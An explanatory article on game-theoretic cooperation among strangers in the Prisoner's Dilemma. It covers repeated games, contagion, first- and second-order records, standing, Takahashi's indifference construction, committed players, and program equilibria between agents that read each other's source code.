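# Cooperation between strangers who can see each other's histories or source code

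## Strangers in a large population

Cooperation between strangers is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two strangers could both gain from dealing honestly, but each could gain more by cheating, and they do not expect to meet again. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) give the example of Alice, who has to trade with a stranger, Bob. She will probably never deal with him again, so she has little chance to retaliate if he cheats. Courts are of limited help because contracts leave gaps, outsiders cannot verify some facts, and lawsuits cost money. The problem was familiar to merchants in long-distance trade and also arises in online marketplaces. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that buyers and sellers on eBay can be thousands of miles apart and often deal with each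 other only once.

Alice can try to find out how Bob treated other people. If Bob is a computer program, she might read the code that will choose his move. To judge how far either kind of information can replace a lasting relationship, we need models of the temptation to cheat, of a lasting relationship as the benchmark, and of a world in which nobody has such a relationship.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

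The standard model of the temptation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet if both confess, they are worse off than if both had kept silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave them the name and the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

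In the general version two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −l |
| Player defects | 1 + g | 0 |

The gain g is what a player adds to her payoff by defecting on a cooperator, and the loss l is what she loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are positive. Game theorists usually also require g < 1 + l, so that mutual cooperation gives the pair the largest total. Unless a study has its own payoffs, the numerical examples below use g = 0.5 and l = 1, so a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

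Two numbers can describe any Prisoner's Dilemma once its payoffs are rescaled: g, the gain from defecting rather than cooperating against a cooperator, and l, the loss from cooperating rather than defecting against a defector. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) rescale the payoffs by subtracting the mutual-defection payoff from each one and dividing by the difference between the mutual-cooperation and mutual-defection payoffs. For example, payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator become g = 1 and l = 0.5. In theory, rescaling should not change behaviour, and in the laboratory data they pooled, the rescaling factors had no statistically significant effect on cooperation in the games they checked.

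A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing her own while the others keep theirs. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect. If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating; if he defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it is also better against any random mixture of the two, and the same holds for Bob. Both therefore get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated. In the running example, the advantage of defecting is larger against a defector (l = 1) than against a cooperator (g = 0.5). That g < l matters a good deal once players respond to each other's records.

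### The repeated game

Suppose now that Alice and Bob trade every week. In a repeated game, the same players play the base game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeatedly. They see each other's earlier moves, and each round counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0 and 1. This discount factor can represent impatience or the probability that another round takes place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice makes little mathematical difference. Experimenters use the second interpretation and end the game at random after each round, with a probability that all the subjects know.

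Cooperation is harder to sustain if both players know which round is last. If they knew the game would stop after round 100, they would defect in that round, since neither could respond later. Expecting this, they would have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end prevents this reasoning from starting, because the players can't identify a final round in which to defect.

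The simplest strategy that then sustains cooperation is permanent punishment: cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on defect in every round. If both players follow it, each gets 1 per round, which is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 1 + g once. After that her partner always defects, and the best she can do is 0 per round. Defection therefore does not pay as long as 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or

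δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.5 the threshold is 1/3. A relationship that continues with probability 1/3 after each round lasts only one and a half rounds on average, but that is just enough to sustain cooperation. The threshold does not depend on the loss l, because a player considering defection is never the lone cooperator. The threat is also credible, since a player who expects her partner to defect forever does best by defecting too.

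No other strategy can lower the threshold in the running example, because a player can guarantee herself at least 0 by always defecting, and permanent punishment already holds her to 0. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 1/2, as the formula gives for g = 1. Below 1/2, the only equilibrium in that example is defection in every period, and at 1/2 many others appear.

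Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, covers all the average payoffs that meet two conditions:

- They are feasible, which means that the players could reach them by some mixture of the outcomes of the base game.
- They give each player more than her minmax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold her when she makes her best reply to what they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0.

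For any such payoffs, if the players discount the future little enough, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium that delivers them. Fudenberg and Maskin's short proof uses the same idea as above. Everyone follows a plan that produces the desired payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others hold her to her minmax payoff forever. When δ is close enough to 1, this loss outweighs any one-time gain from departing.

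The range of equilibria is wide. In the running example, Alice could cooperate in every round while Bob defects in half of them, so that Alice averages 0 and Bob averages 1.25. A mixture slightly better for Alice is an equilibrium for patient players, even though it looks unfair. Defection in every round is also an equilibrium, at every δ. The folk theorem therefore shows which outcomes players can sustain but doesn't predict which one will occur.

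Fudenberg and Maskin need an extra condition only for games with more than two players, to ensure that carrying out the punishment is in the punishers' interest. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need this condition because mutual defection is both the harshest punishment and an equilibrium of the base game.

### The population game

In the population game, players have no fixed partner. Each role in the base game has its own very large population, for example one of buyers and one of sellers. In every round, each buyer plays once with a randomly matched seller, and the two never meet again. Each player remembers what happened in her own matches and knows nothing about anyone else's. Her strategy is a rule that gives an action, possibly a random one, for every history she might have had.

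After each round, a player survives with probability γ, and a newcomer with an empty history replaces each player who dies. Survivors and newcomers mix freely, so players don't know the age of the person they face. Players add up their payoffs over their lives, but a payoff k rounds away counts γᵏ times as much as one today, because that is the chance of living to collect it. The survival probability γ therefore plays the same role as δ in the repeated game. An average life lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 100 rounds when γ = 0.99. Whatever the players do, the age distribution settles so that a share (1 − γ)γᵏ of the population has already played k rounds. With γ = 0.99, 1% of players are new and about 37% have played at least 100 rounds.

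One could instead let all players start together, live forever and discount the future by γ. The argument below works for both versions, but they aren't equivalent in some richer models. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, separates survival from patience because survival also determines how many old and young players there are. In his model, where players can erase parts of their own record, that mix affects their incentives.

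The idea of drawing players from populations dates back to the beginnings of equilibrium theory. In a 1950 passage quoted in *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, John Nash imagined a population for each position in a game, with participants selected at random from each population and a stable average frequency for every action. He could then interpret an equilibrium as a description of average behaviour, without assuming that each participant reasons perfectly about the others.

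In the population game with private histories, average play must indeed be a Nash equilibrium of the base game, in every single round. Fix round n and consider the sellers whom a buyer, Alice, might meet. They have different histories and may act differently, but Alice cannot tell them apart. All that matters to her is their average play,

q(n) = Σ μ(n, h) · π(h),

where the sum runs over all histories h, μ(n, h) is the share of sellers who have history h in round n, and π(h) is what a seller with that history does.

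Nothing Alice did earlier can change q(n). Her past partners may have changed their behaviour because of her, and so may the people they met afterwards, but these are so few players in an effectively unlimited population that her chance of meeting any of them is zero. Her future partners' play is therefore a fixed sequence that her actions can't affect. She maximises her lifetime payoff by treating each round as a separate one-shot problem and making a best reply to q(n).

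In equilibrium every buyer, whatever her history, plays a best reply to the sellers' average play. A mixture of best replies is also a best reply, so the buyers' average play is a best reply to the sellers' average play. The same reasoning applies to the sellers, so the two averages form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

The result concerns averages, and in some games individuals can differ from the average. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Half of each population could always show heads and the other half always tails, so that the average is the fifty-fifty equilibrium even though nobody randomises.

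The Prisoner's Dilemma leaves no such room. If a share p of the partners cooperates, defecting rather than cooperating gains a player

p·g + (1 − p)·l,

which is positive for every p. In the running example it is 1 − 0.5p, so the gain is never less than 0.5. Everyone defects, in every round, at every age.

This argument doesn't depend on the survival probability γ, so no value of γ is high enough to make cooperation possible. Suppose γ = 0.99 and everybody cooperates until a partner defects on them, then defects for the rest of their life. A newcomer who always defects meets a new cooperator in each round, so her expected lifetime payoff is 1.5 × 100 = 150, while everybody else's is 100. In a repeated game with δ = 0.99, the same behaviour would have given her only 1.5 in total. Longer lives increase the defector's advantage, because she gets 0.5 more than a cooperator in every round.

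Cooperation between strangers is harder to sustain in a large population. In a small community, a player who is cheated can defect against her next partner, who then does the same, until the defections reach the player who cheated first. As Pei recounts, Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that fear of this contagion can keep players cooperative even when they have no information about each other's histories. But the number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection needs at least about twenty rounds to reach everyone in a community of a million. For any given discount factor δ, the threat is too delayed to deter cheating once the population is large enough. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, therefore rule out cooperation without further information both in an infinite population and in a finite one that is large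 relative to the discount factor.

### What is missing, and two remedies

If Alice cheats Bob in the repeated game, she plays Bob again in the next round, and he can respond to what she did. In the population game she plays Carol next, who can't respond because she doesn't know what Alice did to Bob. The two games can otherwise be identical, with the same payoffs, the same patience and the same uncertain end.

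Wolitzky lists essentially two ways to restore cooperation in infinite populations: let some pairs or small groups meet repeatedly, or give players information about their current partner. The first is not available to strangers, who by definition don't meet repeatedly.

One kind of information is the partner's history. Suppose Carol sees what Alice did to others before choosing, and every newcomer starts in good standing. A player in good standing cooperates with partners in good standing and defects on partners in bad standing. She loses her good standing if she defects on a partner who has it. Players in bad standing always defect. If Alice cheats Bob, she gets 1.5 once, and every later partner defects on her. The calculation is the same as in the repeated game, with γ in place of δ, so without errors the threshold is again 1/3. Clark and colleagues base their proofs on strategies of this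 kind. However, Carol needs more than a list of Alice's defections, because some of them may have been justified punishments of players in bad standing. The first large question about records is what happens when she sees only that list.

Strangers may instead see each other's source code. In a program game, each player submits a program, the programs read each other, and each then chooses an action in the base game. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both get 1. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's CliqueBot defects and she gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. This works in a single round and doesn't require the players to be patient. Programs that respond to more than an exact copy are harder to write. The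 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one player who resolves to do the same as the other, while the other resolves to do the opposite. No pair of actions satisfies both resolutions. Similarly, two programs that run each other to find out each other's move can loop forever without choosing an action.

Histories and source code provide similar information. If Carol already knows the rule that Alice follows, she needs only Alice's history to work out what Alice will do in this round. Without the rule, the history shows only what Alice did in situations she has met, not what she would do in others. Source code covers every situation in principle, although it may be impossible to prove from the code what the program will do. A partial view of either might lead to better outcomes than a full one, but this remains an open conjecture. The theorems on histories and source code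 come first below, followed by the simulations, the experiments and the evidence from markets.

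## Theorems on strategies that respond to a partner's record

### Contagion without records

In a small community, contagion can deter cheating even if players never learn whom they are playing. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori gave an example in which each player knows only what happened in her own matches. Under the contagion strategy his players use, a player cooperates as long as all her matches have ended in mutual cooperation. After any other result, she defects against every partner for good.

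Suppose the running example has four players, who form two random pairs in each round, and Alice cheats Bob and then keeps defecting. In the next round, she meets Bob again with probability 1/3 and gets 0, while Carol and Dan continue to cooperate with each other. With probability 2/3, she meets Carol or Dan and gets 1.5, while Bob defects on the other one, so everybody defects from then on. Her expected payoff is 1.5 in the first round, 1 in the second, 1/3 in the third, 1/9 in the fourth and so on. Her total discounted payoff is 1.5 + δ/(1 − δ/3), compared with 1/(1 − δ) if she always cooperates. Always cooperating is at least as good for her if δ is at least about 0.535. With only two players, the threshold is 1/3, as in the repeated game.

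In a larger community Alice can cheat for longer before the defections reach her. As an approximation, suppose she meets only cooperators for T rounds and only defectors afterwards. She then gets 1.5(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ), and cheating does not pay if

δᵀ ≥ g/(1 + g) = 1/3.

This is the repeated-game condition with δᵀ in place of δ. Since the number of defectors roughly doubles each round, T is about 20 for a million players, and δ must be about 0.95. For eight billion players T is about 33, and δ must be about 0.97.

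The threshold rises slowly, so Wolitzky describes the requirement as quite permissive. Contagion remains a Nash equilibrium as the number of players N grows, as long as (1 − δ) log N goes to 0. However, a larger community does not make its players more patient. At δ = 0.95, contagion stops deterring Alice once there are more than a few million players.

Bob must also be willing to start defecting after Alice has cheated him. *Lecture 16* (Pei 2023) explains why he may prefer not to. If this is the first defection he has seen, he believes that hardly anyone else is defecting yet, and he can slow the spread by continuing to cooperate. Kandori's theorem assumes that the loss l is large enough for the risk of meeting someone who is already defecting to outweigh this benefit. But the required l becomes implausibly large as the population grows. Under this strategy, a single mistake also ends cooperation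 for good.

Glenn Ellison removed the condition on l in 1994 by making the punishment milder. In his first version, everyone sees the same random number after each round, and some values trigger an amnesty, after which all players cooperate again. Ellison chooses the probability of an amnesty so that a player who has seen only cooperation is exactly indifferent between cooperating and cheating. Bob then prefers to defect, because one more defector makes less difference when somebody else is already spreading defection. In the four-player example with δ = 0.9, the punishment should continue after each round with probability 0.535/0.9, or about 0.59.

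Ellison's second version needs no shared random number. The players divide the rounds into several interleaved games. With three games, for example, rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on form one game, and rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on form another. A defection in one game has consequences only in that game. If there are N games, the next round of the same game is N rounds away and counts δᴺ times as much as the current one. Very patient players can therefore behave as if they were less patient. This technique, now known as threading, is also useful with records. With either version, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation for any g and l and any fixed number of players, and payoffs stay close to those of full cooperation when players make rare, independent mistakes.

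Contagion works in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because defecting always gives the higher payoff in the current round, so a player loses nothing immediately by punishing. In a market, a buyer who got a bad product from one seller still expects the next seller to be honest, so she would lose by refusing to buy. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) extended contagion to games of this kind. Their equilibrium begins with a long trust-building phase in which defections have no immediate consequences. By the time a buyer has to punish, she can believe that the cheating began long ago and that many others will punish too. As in Kandori's and Ellison's theorems, the players see only their own matches, and the patience they need depends on the size of the community.

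### The punisher's record

In a large population Carol needs to see something about Alice before she plays. Clark and colleagues assume that each player carries a record and that two players who meet see each other's records and nothing else. After the match, a fixed rule updates both records. They distinguish three kinds:

- A first-order record changes only with the player's own actions.
- A second-order record changes with the actions of both players in the match.
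- An interdependent record can also change with what the partner's record was at the time.

They count the ratings on eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order because users rate a partner without any information about how that partner's earlier partners behaved. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback that a partner left for others, which adds second-order information.

Suppose Carol sees a complete and accurate list of Alice's past actions, which is a first-order record. Cooperating unless the partner has ever defected is not an equilibrium strategy. Once Alice has defected, every partner defects on her, yet the strategy still requires her to cooperate with partners who have clean records, which lowers her payoff by 1 each time and gains her nothing. The strategy therefore needs a second rule that a player who has ever defected must defect on everyone. Two players then cooperate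 only if both have clean records.

When two players with clean records meet, each faces the same choice as under permanent punishment in the repeated game, because every later partner sees a defection and responds to it. Neither gains by cheating if

γ ≥ g/(1 + g) = 1/3.

Now suppose Carol, whose record is clean, meets Alice, whose record is not. Alice will defect. If Carol defects too, she gets 0, but the list now shows a defection by Carol, and every later partner will defect on her. She gets 0 for the rest of her life. If she cooperates instead, she loses l in this round but keeps her clean record, which is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). Punishing Alice is at least as good as sparing her if

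0 ≥ −l + γ/(1 − γ), or γ ≤ l/(1 + l) = 1/2.

A player with a spoiled record has nothing left to protect and always does best by defecting. The strategy is therefore an equilibrium exactly when γ lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, gives the same limits in a summary of work by Satoru Takahashi, with δ in place of γ.

The upper limit means that cooperation fails if players live too long. At γ = 0.4, a clean record is worth 0.67 to Carol, but she would lose 1 by sparing Alice to protect it, so she punishes Alice. At γ = 0.9, a clean record is worth 9, and no one would give it up to punish a stranger. But if nobody punishes, a record of defections does Alice no harm, so she gains by cheating. Cooperation therefore requires an average life of between one and a half and two rounds.

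Since x/(1 + x) rises with x, the lower limit is below the upper one only if g < l. When g = l, only one value of γ satisfies both limits, and when g > l, none does. If we swapped the two numbers in the running example, so that g = 1 and l = 0.5, γ would have to be at least 1/2 and at most 1/3.

More elaborate strategies based on the same list have the same problem. Let Δ be how much higher Carol's future payoff is if she cooperates today than if she defects. Her record will show only her own action, so Δ does not depend on what her partner does. She is willing to cooperate with a cooperator only if Δ ≥ g, and to defect on a defector only if Δ ≤ l. If g > l, both conditions cannot hold, so any record system that makes her cooperate with cooperators also makes her cooperate with defectors. Each player therefore treats partners the same whatever their records, so a good record brings no benefit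 and everyone does better by defecting.

Clark and colleagues prove this for strict equilibria, in which any player who departs from the prescribed action is worse off, whatever the two players' records are. Under any first-order record system, if g ≥ l, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to defect. If g > l, the result extends to all equilibria in which players do not randomise. The boundary case g = l arises whenever cooperating benefits the partner and reduces the player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does.

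The difficulty arises only when players must punish with the same action they would use to cheat. Clark and colleagues consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player can also walk away, which leaves both with less than they would get from mutual cooperation. Carol can then walk away from Alice instead of defecting on her. A player who expects a partner to cooperate has no reason to walk away, so the record doesn't need to count walking away as an offence. With this option, first-order records can sustain cooperation without distinguishing punishers from cheats.

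### Standing

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the remedy is to judge players by their standing. A player loses good standing by defecting on someone in good standing, but not by defecting on someone in bad standing.

If Carol is in good standing and meets Alice, who is not and will therefore defect, Carol can now defect and get 0 or cooperate and get −l. Her standing afterwards is the same either way, so she is better off by l if she punishes Alice, however long she expects to play. The upper limit on γ disappears, and only the repeated-game condition γ ≥ g/(1 + g) remains, whether g is above or below l.

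Clark and colleagues name Robert Rosenthal's 1979 work on games with varying opponents as an antecedent of this result. Rosenthal concentrated on the existence of equilibria and on examples. The second main result of Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* is a folk theorem for communities in which each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. With a systematic rule for revising the labels, the community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proved a related theorem in 1995 for large populations in which players see each other's "status". It covers every action that, when both players take it, gives each of them more than their pure-strategy minmax payoff. Punishment is permanent, and the theorem assumes that nobody makes mistakes.

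Whether Alice's defection on Bob was justified depends on Bob's standing at the time. His standing depends on whether his own earlier defections were justified, and therefore on the standing of his earlier partners. If all players started together and Carol had only raw histories, checking a partner who had played t rounds could require the histories of 2ᵗ − 1 other players, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. A trustworthy record-keeper who updates everyone's label after each match makes this search unnecessary. Carol then needs to see only one label, good or bad, which summarises information about people neither she nor Alice has met.

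A second-order record, which lets Carol see both actions in each of Alice's past matches, can replace the label. In this equilibrium, players in good standing cooperate with Alice as long as she is in good standing herself, while players in bad standing always defect. Carol can therefore infer Bob's standing from his action against Alice, without tracing his history. If Alice defected while Bob cooperated, she cheated him; if both defected, she was punishing him. This inference relies on Bob having acted as he intended. If a player in bad standing cooperates by accident, the person who punishes him appears to have cheated.

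Wolitzky's version of the theorem uses this kind of record. A player is in good standing if all her past matches ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so a cooperator whose partner cheats her also loses her standing. This harshness is useful in games where punishing a partner lowers a player's payoff in the current round, because anyone who doesn't punish a partner in bad standing loses her own standing too. It is unnecessary in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting against a defector already gives the higher payoff.

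His theorem covers outcomes where everyone takes the same action, such as universal cooperation, while the folk theorem for two fixed players also covers unequal outcomes.

### Cooperation among indifferent players

Second-order information is hard to keep track of, and many records contain only what a person did. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, asks whether a community can sustain cooperation with first-order records alone. His players see all of their current partner's past actions without any loss of payoff, but not how that partner's earlier partners behaved. In his model everyone starts at the same time, lives forever and discounts by δ. The calculations below use γ instead, which gives a single player the same incentives.

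When g < l, threading extends the strategy with the 1/3 to 1/2 window to patient players. Suppose γ = 0.9, which is far above the window. Players divide the rounds into seven interleaved games and judge a partner only by what she did 7, 14, 21 and so on rounds ago. A defection today then affects only every seventh later round, so the relevant factor is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which lies inside the window. Carol is again willing to punish, because doing so puts only one-seventh of her later rounds at risk, starting seven rounds from now.

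According to Celiktemur, this works whenever

γ > g(1 + l)/((1 + g)l),

which is 2/3 in the running example. The right-hand side is the lower limit of the window divided by the upper one. If γ is above this ratio, the powers γ, γ², γ³ and so on decrease in steps too small to jump over the window. At γ = 0.55 they do jump over it, from 0.55 to about 0.30, and no number of interleaved games helps. The resulting equilibrium is strict, and it needs only a short record. With γ = 0.9, the last seven actions are enough, because a player who has ever defected in one of the interleaved games defects in every later round of that game.

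Takahashi's main construction works for any g and l, including g > l. It keeps every player exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so that she is willing to do whatever her partner's record calls for. Give each player a score V between 0 and 1, calculated from her own past actions. Newcomers start at 1. Whoever meets her cooperates with probability V, whatever that partner's own score is. The score is also her expected average payoff per round from then on, and the update rule has to make this true whichever action she takes:

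V = (1 − γ) × (today's expected payoff) + γ × (new score).

Today she expects V − (1 − V)l if she cooperates and V(1 + g) if she defects. Write k for (1 − γ)/γ. Solving for the new score gives

- V + k·l·(1 − V) after she cooperates,
- V·(1 − k·g) after she defects.

If γ = 0.8, then k = 0.25. If Alice has a perfect score and cheats, her score falls from 1 to 0.875, and her next partner will defect on her with probability 1/8. She gets 1.5 in this round and can expect an average of 0.875 afterwards, so her overall expected payoff is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, the same as if she had cooperated. Her score then rises to about 0.91 if she cooperates in the next round, or falls to about 0.77 if she cheats again.

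Suppose Carol, who has a perfect score, meets Alice, whose score is 0.875. Carol should defect with probability 1/8. If she punishes Alice this way, her own score still drops, just as Alice's did. But Alice is certain to cooperate, because her action depends on Carol's score and not on her own. Carol therefore gains g by defecting, which exactly offsets her later loss from the lower score. Under the earlier strategy, Carol faced a defector, so she gained nothing to offset the damage to her record.

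The scores must stay between 0 and 1, which requires k·l ≤ 1 and k·g ≤ 1, or equivalently γ ≥ l/(1 + l) and γ ≥ g/(1 + g). In the running example, both conditions hold when γ is at least 1/2, with no upper limit. Newcomers can also start at any other score x, which gives everyone an average payoff of x, so the equilibria cover all symmetric payoffs from 0 to 1. When γ is below 1/2 but at least 1/3, the earlier strategy works without threading. First-order records can therefore sustain full cooperation at every γ at which the repeated game can. The same reasoning covers every other Prisoner's Dilemma, because the l/(1 + l) bound matters only when g < l.

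In a belief-free equilibrium of the two-player repeated game, each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever has happened before, so she never needs to work out what the other has seen. Takahashi shows that, if strangers can see second-order records, every symmetric equilibrium of this kind has a counterpart in the population. When Carol meets Alice, she acts as if she had been Alice's partner in all of Alice's earlier matches. The equilibrium described above needs only first-order records because Carol responds to Alice's actions alone.

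Unlike contagion, the equilibrium works in a population of any finite size without requiring more patience as the population grows. The matching does not even have to be uniform. Takahashi also shows that it is robust to noise in the choice of actions. What happens after a larger shock depends on g and l. If many players defect by mistake and the average score falls to m, the update rule changes the average in each round by

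k(l − g)·m(1 − m).

After the shock, cooperation gradually returns to 100% if g < l and stays at the level the shock left it if g = l. If g > l, it dies out, even though the equilibrium exists in that case too.

Indifference also weakens the construction. Carol gains nothing by adjusting her action to Alice's score, so she has no reason to look at it. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past has even an infinitesimal cost. Awaya restores a folk theorem by letting players talk to each other. Carol also needs a long record to calculate the score. Celiktemur reports that when g ≠ l, no equilibrium of this kind exists if players can see only a limited number of past actions. When g = l, the partner's last action is enough. Carol cooperates if her partner has just cooperated, and cooperates with probability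 1 − g/(γ(1 + g)) if her partner has just defected. Heller and Mohlin show that both contagion and Takahashi's construction fail once a small share of the population follows fixed strategies.

These theorems all assume that players cannot alter their records. In Pei's model, where players can erase entries, the condition on g and l is reversed. If g ≤ l, players never cooperate in equilibria that are robust to small private differences in payoffs. If g > l, some cooperation is possible, but only if players' lives are of intermediate length. Junior players cooperate to earn a first good entry, which makes them senior, and then defect on everyone. If lives are very long, there are so many seniors that the status is not worth earning, and players almost always defect.

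## Theorems on noisy records and committed players

The strategies in the previous section work only if everybody calculates correctly and expects everybody else to do so. Glenn Ellison himself doubted this was realistic in a large population, where at least a few people are likely to misjudge the others, have unusual preferences or make poor decisions. Heller and Mohlin therefore add committed players, who follow a fixed strategy whether or not it benefits them. Even an arbitrarily small share of these players changes which kinds of cooperation survive.

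### What committed players destroy

Suppose a million people follow Kandori's contagion strategy, except for one who always defects. The defector's first partner starts defecting in the second round, and after about twenty rounds nearly everybody defects. Alice, one of the others, may meet only cooperators for a while, but she knows that defection is spreading and will soon reach her whatever she does, so she has little to lose by cheating. Ellison pointed out this problem, which affects his own equilibria as well as Kandori's.

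Takahashi's construction fails for a different reason. It keeps Carol indifferent only if she can't predict her partner's action from his record. If she has a perfect score, her partner is sure to cooperate, and her gain of g = 0.5 from defecting equals her later loss.

If a few players decide by coin toss in every round, a long record with about half defections probably belongs to one of them. Against such a partner, Carol's gain from defecting is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while the later loss is the same as before, so she strictly prefers to defect. No rule for updating her score can exactly offset both a gain of 0.5 and a gain of 0.75, so she can't be indifferent against every partner unless g = l. Otherwise, the construction works only if all committed players happen to defect exactly as often as everybody else, which Heller and Mohlin rule out by assumption.

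### A small sample of past actions

In Heller and Mohlin's main model, an infinite population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Before each meeting, a player sees k of her partner's past actions, drawn at random from his whole history. She doesn't see what his earlier partners did. Players live forever and care about their average payoff per round.

The model has no first round. Heller and Mohlin look for steady states, in which the samples that players see lead to behaviour that produces the same samples. A set of strategies can have several steady states. For example, if everyone sees three actions and copies the most frequent one, the population can cooperate forever, defect forever or do each half the time.

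At least one type of committed player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects after every possible sample, so every sample occurs. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria as the share of committed players goes to zero. Universal defection is always a perfect equilibrium. Whether cooperation is also one depends on g, l and k.

If g < l and k is at least 2, it does. Players then use the following rule:

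- If the sample shows no defection, cooperate.
- If it shows two or more, defect.
- If it shows exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate, or everyone randomises.

In the running example, suppose k = 2 and all committed players toss coins. Heller and Mohlin's formula then implies that about 15% of the other players, whom they call normal, defect after seeing a single defection. Committed players are rare, but so are defections in a population that cooperates. Someone with one defection in his sample therefore has about a 35% chance of being committed. Otherwise, he is a normal player who once punished somebody. With two defections in the sample, he is almost certainly committed.

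If Alice defects, on average two later partners will see the defection in their samples. Each of them responds by defecting with a probability of about 0.147, which lowers her payoff by 1 + l = 2, from 1 to −1. Her expected later loss is 2 × 0.147 × 2, or about 0.59. Her immediate gain depends on whom she is facing now, but the later loss is the same against any partner.

| Defections in partner's sample | Chance that he defects now | Gain from defecting | Later cost |
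|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Alice cooperates in the first case, is indifferent in the second and defects in the third. The share of strict players, who punish a single defection, also moves back toward 15% if it drifts away. Below 15%, players lose less by cheating, so punishing a single defection becomes worthwhile and strict players earn more than lenient ones. Above 15%, strict players earn less.

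No other rule based on these samples supports full cooperation. If nobody responded to a single defection, Alice could defect in 1% of her meetings. A partner would see two defections only once in 10,000 meetings, so Alice would gain 0.005 per round and lose at most 0.0002. If everybody responded to a single defection, each defection would cause two more on average, and cooperation would collapse. With 15% strict players, each defection causes only about 0.29 more.

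Under this rule, players defect on anyone who has defected at least a fixed number of times in the last k rounds. It is a variant of image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. Heller and Mohlin show that for g < l and k ≥ 2, the rule works whatever the committed players do and withstands small groups who switch strategies together. It also tolerates mistakes in observation, and mistakes in action as long as they are about as rare as committed players.

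If g > l, universal defection is the only perfect equilibrium, no matter how many actions players see. Swapping the two numbers in the running example gives g = 1 and l = 0.5. Alice gains 1 by defecting on a partner with a clean sample and 0.75 by defecting on a coin-tosser, and she loses the same amount later in both cases. If she defects on anyone, it should be the people most likely to cooperate. When players treat those with good records worst, someone who always defects meets at least as much cooperation as anybody else. Defecting also gives her a higher payoff in every meeting than cooperating would, so she does better than anyone who ever cooperates.

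With k = 1, cooperation requires g < l and also g < 1 (the paper's introduction allows g = 1 as well). A player who sees only one action can't distinguish someone who always defects from someone who defected once. If a share q of players defects after seeing a defection, a player who always defects gets 1 + g from the rest, or (1 − q)(1 + g) on average. This must not exceed 1.

The value of q depends on what the committed players do. If they defect with probability β whatever they see, the formula for q implies that permanent defection earns less than cooperation when β > g. The more often committed players defect, the more willing others are to punish a single defection. In the running example, coin-tossers are at the limit, because q is 1/3 and permanent defection earns 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, the same as cooperation. If the committed players defect 90% of the time, permanent defection earns about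 0.92. Since β can't exceed 1, no committed behaviour of this kind protects cooperation when g > 1.

In the borderline case g = l, many strategies sustain cooperation, including some like Takahashi's, but none of them withstands a small group of players switching strategy together. Among strangers who see only actions, a higher l helps cooperation because it makes players more willing to punish. By contrast, Heller and Mohlin note that earlier theory and experiments on repeated games suggest that a lower l makes cooperation between fixed partners easier.

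These results rely partly on stationarity, the assumption that a player's action can depend only on the sample she sees, not on the date, the order of the sampled actions or her own past. Stationarity ensures that someone who has defected more often is also more likely to defect now. To find out how much the results depend on this assumption, Heller and Mohlin also study a conventional model with a first round, a discount factor δ, unrestricted strategies and samples of the last k actions. Full cooperation is still impossible when g > l, but partial cooperation may be possible. They conjecture that players could sustain it with a strategy of cooperating more after they have recently defected more often.

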